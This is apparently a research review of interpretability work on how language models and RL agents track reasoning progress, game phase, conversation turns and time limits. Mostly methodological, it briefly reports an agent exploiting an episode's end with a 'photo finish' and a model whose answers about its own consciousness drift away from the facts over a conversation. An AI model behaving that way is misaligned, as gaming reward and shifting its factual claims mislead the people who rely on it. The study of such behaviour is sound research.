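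In one of their examples, the model was asked for the ninth Fibonacci number. Without the edit, it reached 34, checked the sum, and then recalculated the answer with a different formula, using 1,872 tokens. With the edit, it listed the numbers once and stopped after 293 tokens. A fixed penalty on the few words that introduce a new check could have the same effect.

Lowering the scores of certain words is enough to shorten a model's reasoning. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave "wait", "hmm", "again" and similar words such low scores that models could not write them, without editing any hidden states. QwQ-32B's average length on a set of competition problems fell from 7,542 tokens to 5,267, and its accuracy rose from 91 to 96 percent. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that penalising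 such words in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller relative of the Qwen model that Eisenstadt and colleagues used, saved about 1,000 tokens per response with little loss of accuracy.

The objection leaves open the possibility that these models have a progress signal and use it. Any signal that controls when reasoning stops must eventually change the score of the closing marker. When Sheng and colleagues pushed activations along their direction for reasoning length, that score changed much more than the scores of randomly chosen words. This change could be the last step of a real control mechanism or the direct effect of a vector that happens to raise the marker's score.

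### What control would decide

At the last layer, no control can separate the two explanations, because adding the vector is almost the same as adding the word bonuses. Comparing θ with a random direction would not help much either, because the random direction would favour arbitrary words. θ could easily shorten the reasoning more than the random direction does just by favouring closing words.

The experiment therefore has to use an earlier layer. A researcher could fit θ there, add it to the hidden state, and record how much each word's score changes on average. The comparison run would leave the hidden states alone and add those average changes directly to the word scores. If this shortens the reasoning as much as the edit does, the average changes are enough to explain the effect. If the edit has a larger or better-timed effect, the later layers must be combining the signal with the text.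 The edit might, for instance, raise the closing marker's score sharply once the model has a result but hardly at all in the middle of a calculation.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for a different task, in which a model labels the relation between two statements as entailment or contradiction. It compares steering at layer 13 with adding a constant of 3 to the label scores or subtracting it from them, which matches the shift that steering caused. Steering only at the final label token produced the whole effect, while steering only during the reasoning before it had none, so the intervention overrode the label without changing the reasoning.

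The same split would work for progress. One version of the experiment would edit only the tokens where the closing marker is already likely, and another would edit only tokens well before that. If the early edits make the model finish sooner, even though they stop before the ending, their effect has persisted through the model's later computation or its choice of reasoning steps. The matched word-score comparison would again be needed, because adding early bonuses to word scores can also change which steps the model writes.

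### One turn of a helix

Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe a different kind of progress signal in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* (listed for ICML 2026). They applied principal component analysis to activations from Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models solving GSM8K problems and a controlled arithmetic task. In a few dimensions, the activations followed a curve that completed exactly one revolution over each reasoning chain. The curve grew larger from layer to layer, so the layers together formed an elliptical cone. On this account, the angle around the curve measures progress, and a quarter turn corresponds to a progress value of 0.25.

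Rufail and colleagues tested the helix with three interventions:

- Replacing the natural curve with an artificial helix of constant speed made the models' reasoning collapse.
- Ablating the attention heads that contributed most to the curve made outputs longer.
- Moving activations onto a helix that turned faster or slower, by a factor γ, gave control over output length. Accuracy was highest at γ = 0.85.

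The curve itself is weak evidence, because principal component analysis produces such curves from data that contain no cycle. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. They proved that for a long walk in many dimensions, the position along component k at step t of n is proportional to

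cos(πkt/n)

The first component traces half a cosine cycle and accounts for about 61 percent of the variance. The second traces a full cycle and accounts for about 15 percent. A simulated random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

Even the single revolution can come from such a walk. Spectral analysis describes a curve as a sum of waves that complete one, two or more cycles over the chain. Rufail and colleagues report that the one-cycle wave, which makes exactly one revolution, was dominant. In the random walk, a one-cycle sine wave accounts for 72 percent of the variation in the first component, though that component isn't a full cycle. The second component is a one-cycle cosine wave. A sine plotted against a cosine gives an ellipse, so the dominant part of the walk goes round an ellipse once. If activations also grow in size through the layers, as they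 often do because each layer adds to the residual stream, the ellipses form a cone.

Neuroscientists have had the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Shinn analysed it in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). As Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain in a commentary on that paper, oscillating components can appear when signals are merely smooth in time, or when they are copies of one signal with different delays. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation for delays. If one unit follows a signal z(t) and another follows it with a small time shift τ, then

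z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

The analysis will therefore find the signal and its rate of change as separate components. If the signal rises and falls once, plotting one component against the other gives a closed loop. A single burst of activity in the middle of a reasoning chain could produce such a loop if some dimensions responded slightly later than others.

Hidden states depend heavily on the current word, so they are not a random walk, but averaging over many chains removes much of that variation and leaves a smooth drift. Zuo and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens have similar states even in an untrained model, so some of the drift probably comes from the architecture alone. Repeating the helix analysis on an untrained model and on ordinary prose would show how much of the curve is specific to reasoning. Researchers could also fit the components on some chains and project others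 onto them. A random drift would go in a different direction in each chain, so the curve would disappear in the held-out chains. If the curve remained, progress would be decodable, but the circular shape might still be an artefact of a gradual change that the chains share.

Some helices pass stricter tests. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a helix and add two numbers by constructing the point for their sum, and they confirmed this with interventions. Their claim predicts exactly which number the model should give after a change to the helix, whereas a claim about output length predicts only that answers get longer or shorter.

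### Which of the helix interventions survive

The artefact affects how we interpret the curve's shape. It can't by itself explain why changing activations alters the length of an answer, so we need to assess the interventions separately.

The collapse under an artificial helix is poor evidence that the model uses the curve to measure progress. If the curve encoded only progress, an artificial curve that advanced evenly should change the timing of the answer but leave the arithmetic intact. Rufail and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the same dimensions also encode numerical content. This makes their other results harder to interpret, because changing those dimensions may lengthen an answer by disrupting its calculations.

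The evidence from ablating attention heads remains partly valid, because principal component analysis was used to choose the heads but not to measure the outcome, output length. Longer outputs are consistent with losing a progress signal, but they are also common when a model is damaged and starts to repeat itself. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by ablating other heads with a similar effect on ordinary prediction and also measuring accuracy and repetition.

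Length control by rescaling withstands these objections best. If the curve were only a by-product of the analysis, changing the speed of the helix should not change answer length in an orderly way. But moving along the curve could still shift the model towards words typical of an early or late stage, which is a weaker form of the last-layer objection. The experiment would be more convincing if γ = 1 left the answers unchanged and if equally large movements along other smooth curves had less effect on length. It would also have to determine each state's position on the helix without using the answer's true length, which isn't available while the model is writing.

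Even with these controls, the result would be evidence that the model uses some slowly changing signal, but not that the signal is a helix. To support the helix, moving activations along it would have to control length better than moving them along a straight line or a simple arc fitted to the same activations.

### Grades of evidence for use

The evidence that a model uses a progress signal can be ranked from weakest to strongest:

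1. Steering changes the length of answers, without a comparison that rules out word bonuses or general damage. The results of Eisenstadt and colleagues belong here, as does the steering experiment by Merzouk and colleagues, which acted at an earlier layer but had no random-direction control.
2. Steering at an earlier layer changes length more than random directions of the same size and more than a matched change in word scores. Later layers then respond to the direction, but perhaps only at values that do not occur in ordinary use.
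3. Setting the signal to its average value makes endings less well timed, while doing the same to random directions does not. Ordinary behaviour then depends on that part of the state, although it may carry other information as well. Ablating the heads behind the helix would provide similar evidence if ablating comparable heads had less effect and the reasoning stayed intact.
4. Replacing the signal's natural value with one from another episode moves the ending in the predicted direction and by roughly the predicted amount, while the same replacement along random directions does not. The substitution of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to this standard, but it concerns the end of a line. Neither Eisenstadt and colleagues nor Merzouk and colleagues ran such a test for the end of an answer.

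## How to test for phases of games and conversations

Phase is easier to test for in a board game than in a conversation, because the rules determine the exact position after every move. Researchers can calculate properties of that position and check whether the model's hidden states encode them. In a conversation, researchers have to judge where one phase ends and the next begins, and topic, length and wording all change over the turns.

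### What Othello and chess models represent

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs on the board. A disc can change colour but never leaves its square. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was lists of moves, such as D3 and E3.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes read the contents of each square from OthelloGPT's hidden states with about 75 percent accuracy when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". Accuracy was 99.5 percent when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

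The choice of labels matters because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

colour = m × p

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and p but can't multiply them. It can still find the empty squares, of which there are 30 on average over a full game. Finding all of them and guessing the colour of the other 34 would give an accuracy of about 73 percent, close to the 75 percent observed.

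To represent the board this way, the model has to track whose turn it is. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that linear probes on OthelloGPT can also distinguish legal moves from moves that would have been legal only for the other player. But the model can track turns without counting moves. It only needs to switch between two states after each move, except in the rare cases when a player has to pass.

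In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess server. The models read each game one character at a time. In the larger model, linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent in a copy with random weights. Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's and Black's moves, so the choice of probe already accounted for whose turn it was.

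The chess models also estimate the strength of the players, which isn't visible on the board. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for the copy with random weights. Karvonen used only turns 25 to 35 because early moves reveal little about strength. This also kept the stage of the game roughly constant.

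Interventions show that the models use their internal representations of both the board and player skill. Karvonen deleted a piece from the model's internal board without changing the list of moves. The share of the model's next moves that were legal on the altered board rose from about 41 to 92 percent. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a direction for high skill raised the larger model's win rate against a weak chess engine from 17 to 43 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 6 percent.

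### Why a probe for "endgame" will usually succeed

Suppose a linear probe gives a value w_s·h close to 1 when square s is empty and close to 0 when it is occupied. Adding up these values for all 64 squares gives the number of empty squares, and the sum is itself a linear function of the hidden state:

w_1·h + w_2·h + … + w_64·h = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_64)·h

A new probe trained to predict the number of empty squares can find this combined direction even if the model never adds up its components. In Othello every move fills one square, so the number of empty squares is 60 minus the number of moves. If the game continues until the board is full, the same direction also gives remaining length and progress. We therefore can't use Othello to tell whether a model represents phase separately from its move count.

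Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that OthelloGPT's representations of the 64 squares have much in common. They could rebuild the board from one vector for each square and one for each of the three possible contents, combined by a single matrix that depends linearly on the hidden state. The content vectors differed mainly by whether the square was empty or occupied. A probe for the number of discs would therefore combine directions that already share much of their structure.

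The same argument applies to chess pieces. If a rule defines an endgame by how many pieces remain, a probe can add up the pieces over all squares and apply a threshold. Decoding "endgame" therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate phase variable that later layers use instead of the board. Decoding player strength, by contrast, is evidence of something beyond the board, because no sum over the current board gives the players' ratings.

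A change in behaviour late in the game doesn't show that a model tracks the game's phase. Cao and colleagues found that OthelloGPT's probability of making an illegal move rose as games went on, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. Few legal moves are left by then, so even a small error about the board could cause an illegal move.

### The AlphaZero probes

The research that comes closest to probing for game phase studied AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for many human chess concepts in its network. They took some of these from the evaluation formula of the chess engine Stockfish 8, which scores features such as threats and king safety with one set of weights for the middlegame and another for the endgame. It then blends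 the two:

blended score = p × middlegame score + (1 − p) × endgame score

The weight p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. In the trained network, probes after ten layers predicted the blended total with an r² above 0.75.

This result isn't evidence that AlphaZero represents phase, because the endgame score is a formula that the engine can calculate even on the first move of a game, not a label for the position's phase. For example, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a different chess network, calculates the middlegame, endgame and blended versions of 93 Stockfish concepts for every position it samples. The endgame versions of the queens and space terms are zero in every one of those positions.

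AlphaZero's input also makes phase easy to decode. It includes a count of the moves played, and McGrath and colleagues could decode each side's piece count from every layer and from the input itself. They fitted every probe to the raw input for comparison, and a probe for phase would need the same control. Their other control, a random target, would not show whether phase was already decodable from the input.

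Karvonen's chess models have a similar shortcut, because standard notation numbers the moves, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". A probe for elapsed position could succeed even if the model only stored the last move number in its input.

### Two ways to label a game's phase

Chess programs commonly choose their evaluation formula by the number of moves played or by the material left on the board, according to a University of Vermont page on chess engines. Researchers have used both methods to label phases.

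Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, labelled phases by half-moves, where a half-move is one player's move. Half-moves 0 to 29 are the opening, 30 to 79 the middlegame, and 80 onwards the endgame. Otter is a model that predicts the moves people play, and Kumar S used the labels to break down its accuracy:

| Phase | Accuracy from position and player ratings | Accuracy with recent moves and clock added |
|---|---|---|
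| Opening | 44.0% | 52.5% |
| Middlegame | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| Endgame | 54.0% | 62.5% |

The table shows that human moves become easier to predict as games go on. Kumar S didn't probe the hidden states, so the table doesn't show whether Otter represents the phases.

Lichess determines the phase from the position instead. According to *Checkmating One, by Using Many* (2024), it calls a position an endgame when six or fewer queens, rooks, bishops and knights remain on the board, out of 14 at the start. It separates the opening from the middlegame using other features, including how mixed together the two sides' pieces are.

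The two methods often disagree. If the players exchange most of their pieces early, a position at half-move 50 may have only six left, which makes it an endgame under Lichess's method but a middlegame under Kumar S's rule. If they exchange slowly, a position at half-move 90 may have nine pieces left, and the labels are reversed.

Phases based on material can also reverse. If a pawn promotes to a queen, the number of pieces can rise from six to seven, and the game is no longer an endgame under the Lichess rule. A game can also return to the opening if the pieces become less mixed. Because the move count only goes up, these reversals help test whether a model tracks phase or just counts moves.

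### The matched-position test

To find out what a phase probe detects, a researcher can test it on positions with the same move count but different material, and on positions with the same material but different move counts. The table shows the expected AUROC for probes that detect only one of these quantities.

| Test positions | Probe that reads only moves | Probe that reads only material |
|---|---|---|
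| All at half-move 50, with either 6 pieces left or 10 | 0.5 | Near 1 |
| All with 6 pieces left, at either half-move 50 or half-move 100 | Near 1 | 0.5 |

In each row, the positive cases are the ones that look closer to the end of the game. A probe that uses both quantities would score above 0.5 in both rows. Lichess publishes its games, and Karvonen alone used 16 million of them, so even unusual combinations should be easy to find.

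The positions should also all have the same player to move, since whose turn it is changes how the model represents every piece. If the model reads characters, the positions' texts should be of similar length. Researchers should assign whole games to either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical. McGrath and colleagues sampled individual positions, so positions from one game could end up in both sets.

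Cao and colleagues used a control that could help when exact matches are scarce. They wanted to detect illegal moves from the distance that OthelloGPT's hidden state travels between one move and the next. This distance changes over a normal game, so they standardised it separately for each move number, using the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t from 2,000 legal games:

z = (distance − μ_t) / σ_t

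Applying this to a phase probe's output would remove the average effect of move number, but not subtler effects, such as material affecting the output differently early and late in the game.

Matching can rule out move count or material as the whole explanation, but it can't rule out the board, because any sensible definition of a chess phase depends on the position. Showing that the model has a separate phase variable requires an intervention. Kings usually shelter behind their pawns in the middlegame and become active in the endgame. If a researcher sets the supposed phase variable to "endgame" without changing the model's internal board, king moves towards the centre should become more likely. The researcher would have to rerun the board probes after the edit, since Karvonen found that deleting one pawn from the internal board also blurred the others.

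No published study appears to have run the matched-position test on a model's hidden states or probed a model directly for game phase.

### Randomised starting positions

A probe could also seem to recognise the opening when it has only learned the pieces' starting squares, which are the same in every game of ordinary chess. Testing the probe on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, would reveal this.

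In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a chess transformer with 270 million parameters for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. They fitted the probes on positions from ordinary games and tested them on 240 positions from Chess960. They report that accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 percent and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns.

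Their detailed results show a smaller drop. They tested each concept with three kinds of probe, which gives 18 comparisons. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6, and by more than ten points in only four comparisons. Even as a share of the original accuracy, the largest drop was 15 percent.

The model's memory also may not be the cause. The probes may have memorised ordinary positions, or the Chess960 positions may be harder examples of the concepts. One kind of probe, logistic regression, did worse on all six concepts when Lomasov and colleagues trained it on Chess960 rather than ordinary chess. This suggests that the Chess960 positions are harder, though the Chess960 training set had only 40 positions per concept.

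Lomasov and colleagues left out patterns specific to endgames, so they did not test phase. To test it, a researcher could train a phase probe on ordinary games and apply it to the early moves of Chess960 games. If the probe still labelled them as openings, it would have to be relying on more than the usual starting squares. The researcher would first need to change the model's input, because the position descriptions it reads include the move number.

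### How activations drift over a conversation

Language models usually answer as a helpful assistant, but they can take on other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as a bard or a consultant, and averaged its hidden states over the responses in each role. The Assistant Axis is the average state for the default assistant minus the average state for the roles.

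They then held conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and the philosophy of AI. The hidden states stayed near the assistant end of the axis in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy conversations. The pattern was the same for all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

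If the axis measured turn number, conversations on all four subjects should have moved along it in the same way. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message, converted into a vector of its meaning, predicted where the next response would lie on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). The drift in therapy conversations may therefore occur because users disclose more as the conversation goes on.

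The later averages may also describe a different set of conversations than the earlier ones. For each turn, Lu and colleagues averaged over the conversations that had lasted that long, provided there were at least ten. If the longest conversations are also the most emotional, the average will move along the axis even if no single conversation does.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found an even larger change in Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a direction that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then replayed a conversation in which an AI model comes to describe itself as conscious. By the end, the direction had reversed for questions about the model's consciousness, so answers labelled false scored as more factual than answers labelled true. It did not reverse for questions about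 basic science. The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 86 to 36 percent on questions about consciousness but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts.

Lampinen and colleagues also replayed a debate in which one speaker argued that it was conscious and the other denied it. After a few turns, the direction flipped back and forth depending on whose part the model was playing, so it wasn't tracking the turn number, which only goes up. They suggest that the hidden states reflect the role the model is playing. Stories on similar themes had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious.

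The result matters for probing conversation phases because a direction that has one meaning in the opening turns may have another later. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A phase probe therefore needs training examples from every stage and from many subjects.

### Where long conversations end up

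Long conversations between two language models can settle into a recognisable pattern called an attractor state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, its responses started near those of other models and then moved to a region of their own. To measure this separation, they divided the distance between a model's final responses and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final responses. The ratio was between 1.5 and 4.1, so each model's conversations ended up closer to each other than to those of any other model.

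Ko and Geiping used a separate program to convert the text of the models' responses into vectors, and measured those rather than the models' hidden states. They found that late turns differ from early ones in ways that vary by model. A probe could use these differences to tell late turns from early ones without any count of the turns.

The best-known attractor includes something like closing language. Ko and Geiping summarise Anthropic's 2025 description of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. More than 90 percent of the conversations moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude, then dissolved into symbols with very little vocabulary. The gratitude resembles the thanks people often exchange when a conversation is about to end, but it came in the middle and the conversation went on after it, so it may not show that the model had recognised a closing phase. Ko and Geiping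 mention the explanation that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, which would not require any sense of an approaching end.

Drift can also stop long before the conversation does. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had open models play customers in simulated service conversations and measured how far their word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1. They modelled the change in this divergence, D, from one turn to the next as

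D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t

When b is between −1 and 0, the divergence approaches a fixed level, D* = −a/b, and the remaining gap shrinks by a constant factor each turn:

D_t − D* = (1 + b)^t (D_0 − D*)

If b were −0.5, only 3 percent of the gap would be left after five turns, and the measure would be almost the same at turns 5 and 10. Reminding the models of the user's goal also lowered the level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the measure flattens out and falls after a reminder, it can't be used to count turns.

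### Separating turn number from what changes with it

A probe trained to predict turn number would probably succeed on ordinary conversations. Later turns come after more text and more of the model's own words, and the topic has usually developed. Any of these differences could give the probe a good score. The model could also count the markers that chat software inserts at the start of each message.

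*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows how much a probe's score can depend on the structure of the conversations. It tested whether probes could detect from hidden states that a user had not yet given enough information for an answer. Their overall AUROC was about 0.93. Among conversations at the same turn, it fell to about 0.8, and a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did equally well. A simple model that used only the turn number, the total number of turns, the source of the task and the length of the context beat the probes by 0.07 to 0.10.

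No published study appears to have probed directly for turn number in a conversation. Such a study would need conversations where turn number varies independently of everything that normally changes with it. Researchers could edit existing conversations to create these, keeping the final message the same, and then read the probe at that message.

| Edit to the earlier conversation | Turn number | Length in tokens | Content |
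|---|---|---|---|
| Split one long user message into three, with "Go on" as the reply between them | Rises by 2 | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lengthen the model's earlier replies | Unchanged | Rises | Mostly unchanged |
| Replace the earlier turns with unrelated ones of equal length | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |

If the probe counts turns, its estimate should rise by 2 after the first edit and stay the same after the others. If the estimate also changes when the replies get longer, it partly depends on token count. If it changes with the subject, the probe has learned how certain kinds of conversation usually develop.

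Closing phases need a different test, because a conversation can end after three turns or thirty. A researcher could label closings by what the speakers do, such as thanking each other or confirming that nothing is left to discuss, and compare them with other messages at the same turn number. As with phases of reasoning, the baseline should be a classifier given only the recent text.

The test would be harder to pass by recognising words alone if it included false endings, in which the user thanks the model and says goodbye, then returns with a new request. A chess game can similarly leave its endgame when a pawn becomes a queen. At the new request, the estimated probability that the conversation is closing should fall, even though the goodbye is still in the context and the turn number has gone up.

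## How to test for knowledge of time limits and approaching endings

The best action for an agent with a deadline often depends on how much time is left, so researchers can look for knowledge of the ending in what the agent does as well as in its hidden states. Misjudging the time left can make such an agent perform much worse, whereas a chat model usually loses nothing by misjudging when a conversation will end. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on how the agent could have learned about the ending.

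| The end is | Example | What well-timed behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The prompt gives the number of steps left | The agent uses a number in its input and may keep no count of its own |
| Inferable | Every training episode lasted ten steps | Either the agent's memory or something in its surroundings keeps count |
| Hidden | The software stops the run at random | Nothing about tracking, since good timing would have to come from luck or a leak |

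A prompt can combine the stated and inferable cases by giving the total number of steps once and never giving the number left. The agent then knows the limit but has to count the steps it has taken to work out how many remain.

### Why the end matters to an agent trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring high reward over the rest of the episode. Many agents also learn to estimate the value of each situation, which is the total reward they can expect from then on. Suppose an agent earns one point per step and every episode stops after ten steps. After t steps,

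value = 10 − t

The same surroundings are worth eight points with eight steps left and one point with one step left.

An agent that sees only its surroundings has to give them a single value. If it learns from complete episodes, it will settle on the average of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, which is 5.5. Many agents instead learn one step at a time, by adding the reward they just received to their own estimate v for the next situation. On nine steps out of ten this gives 1 + v, and on the last step it gives 1. The estimate settles where

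v = 0.9 × (1 + v) + 0.1 × 1

which gives v = 10. The agent then expects ten points even when it has one step left.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* and proposed adding the remaining time to the agent's input. They tested this on a simulated pole-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps. Agents that received the remaining time learned a value estimate that correctly fell as the episode went on, while standard agents learned a constant estimate.

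A wrong value can lead to wrong actions. In one example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for one point, but after jumping it loses a point on every further step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. If the limit is ten steps and the agent cannot tell which step it is on, it does best never to jump.

Another test for knowledge of the remaining time uses a car stuck in a slow queue on the way to an exit. Waiting moves the car forward one slot with a probability of 50 percent. Overtaking does so with a probability of 80 percent but has a 10 percent risk of a crash. When the car is one slot from the exit, it should overtake if one step is left but wait if ten are left, because waiting then succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. The position is the same in both cases, so an agent that acts differently must have information about the time. Pardo and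 colleagues found that agents whose input included the remaining time adapted to it in this way, while standard agents learned a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position.

The approaching end of an episode can also change behaviour in ways the designers did not plan. A simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward learned to throw itself forward as its time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The fall didn't reduce its reward because the episode was about to stop.

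If the time limit never changes, an agent needs only the elapsed time, which it can measure itself. If every episode ends at step 1,000, an agent that behaves well near the end may have learned what to do around that step without representing how many steps remain. Varying the limit between episodes, and telling the agent what it is, can distinguish an agent that tracks the remaining time from one that tracks only the elapsed time.

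Training can also remove any reason to track the end. Designers often stop episodes early only to give the agent more varied experience. In these cases, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the final situation to the reward, as if the episode had continued. A one-legged robot trained this way on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps. Before testing an agent for knowledge of its time limit, researchers should check whether its training treated the limit as a real ending.

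### How trained agents keep time

An agent that isn't given a clock has to keep track of time itself. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, gave agents a task that neuroscientists use with monkeys. The agent looks at a screen where two cues flash 10 to 100 frames apart. It then has to wait for the same interval before moving its gaze to a target.

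An agent with a memory, a standard recurrent network called an LSTM, reproduced the intervals almost perfectly, including intervals it had not met in training. A second agent had no memory and chose each eye movement from the current frame alone. It also learned the task, but more slowly. Its waiting times varied more, it waited too long on the shortest intervals and not long enough on the longest, and it did worse on new intervals.

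The agent with memory used a counter. Deverett and colleagues summarised its 128 memory units by their first principal component, which rose steadily between the two cues, then fell back to its starting level by the time the agent had to respond. The component measured elapsed time while rising and time remaining while falling. A linear probe should therefore read either quantity if the researcher fits it separately to each half of the task. Deverett and colleagues did not test whether altering the component changed the response, so the agent may not use this component.

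The agent without memory tracked elapsed time by where its gaze was on the screen. After the first cue, its gaze moved along a fixed path. When the second cue flashed, its gaze switched to another path that ended at the target, and longer intervals produced longer paths. A researcher who probed only the memory of such an agent would conclude that it could not measure time. Probing the units that process the current frame would find the information, but would not reveal that it came from outside the agent. Moving the gaze to a different point on the path would show whether the agent relied on gaze position, because its response should then come early or late by a predictable amount.

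A language-model agent can also keep count in its notes. If it writes "step 7", it can read the number back at the next step and add one. A researcher can test for this by changing the 7 to a 12 and checking whether the agent writes "step 13" next.

Deverett and colleagues also fixed the LSTM's weights at random values and trained only the rest of the agent, which learned the task as well as the ordinary version. A random recurrent network evidently carries enough information about elapsed time for later layers to use. Finding this information in an agent's memory with a probe is therefore weak evidence that training put it there.

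Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, found an oscillating clock in an agent's LSTM. The agent watched a video and had to mark every second, third, fourth or fifth frame, depending on the interval it was trained on. Each episode lasted five intervals. A correct mark earned a point, and a wrong or missing mark lost one. When the interval was four frames, the LSTM's units oscillated with a period of four frames. The units with the most influence on the decision to mark an interval oscillated most strongly.

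The oscillation in this agent does not look like an artifact of principal component analysis, which can produce oscillations from data that only drift, as the progress helix showed. The first component of a random walk completes half a cycle over the whole run, whereas this agent's first component completed one cycle per interval, or five per episode. The oscillation also appeared in individual units.

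A clock of this kind measures time within an interval, but it can't show how close the episode is to its end. Its cycle restarts after every mark, so it is in the same state at frames 4 and 16. A linear probe for the number of frames since the start would recover little from the oscillation, even though the oscillation shows exactly when the next mark is due.

To find out whether the trained agent relied on the video, Pednekar and colleagues replaced the video with a blank screen or random frames. The agent earned the maximum of 5 points per episode with the blank screen and 4.35 with random frames, so it was keeping time internally. But new agents trained only on blank, unchanging or random video never learned the task. Agents therefore seem to need coherent video to learn to keep time, but not to do so after training. The memoryless agent would presumably fail if its video were replaced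 in the same way, because it needs to see where it is looking.

Both studies used short intervals, and a clock that works at one scale may fail at another. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj, 2025) describes a memory whose units respond at times spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, so its precision falls in proportion to the length of the interval. Unlike agents with an LSTM, agents with this memory learned robustly across a wide range of time scales.

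### The last-round argument

The most common test of language models' sensitivity to an ending is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five points and the other gets nothing.

Suppose both players know that the game has ten rounds. In round 10, defecting earns more whatever the other player does (five points instead of three if the other cooperates, one instead of zero if the other defects), and there is no later round in which to retaliate. Two players who care only about their own points will therefore both defect. Both can work out in advance that this will happen whatever they do in round 9, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either. The same reasoning applies to each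 earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction.

The argument needs a known last round. Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting now earns 5 points and then 1 per round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

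3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

which means δ ≥ 0.5. If another round is more likely than not, a selfish player can do best by cooperating.

People follow the argument only partly. In experiments with a known last round, they cooperate less as it approaches, but 10 to 20 percent typically still cooperate in that round, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

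### Do language models defect when they know the end?

Affonso had 25 models play ten-round games of this type. The prompt stated the total number of rounds and listed every earlier move, so a model could identify the last round by counting nine entries in the history.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 percent of first rounds and in more than 54 percent of the rounds up to the ninth. It never cooperated in round 10. Its written reasoning changed at the same point, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". The drop is good evidence that the model identified the last round and acted on it. But it took only the first step of backward induction, because full backward induction leads to defection from the first round.

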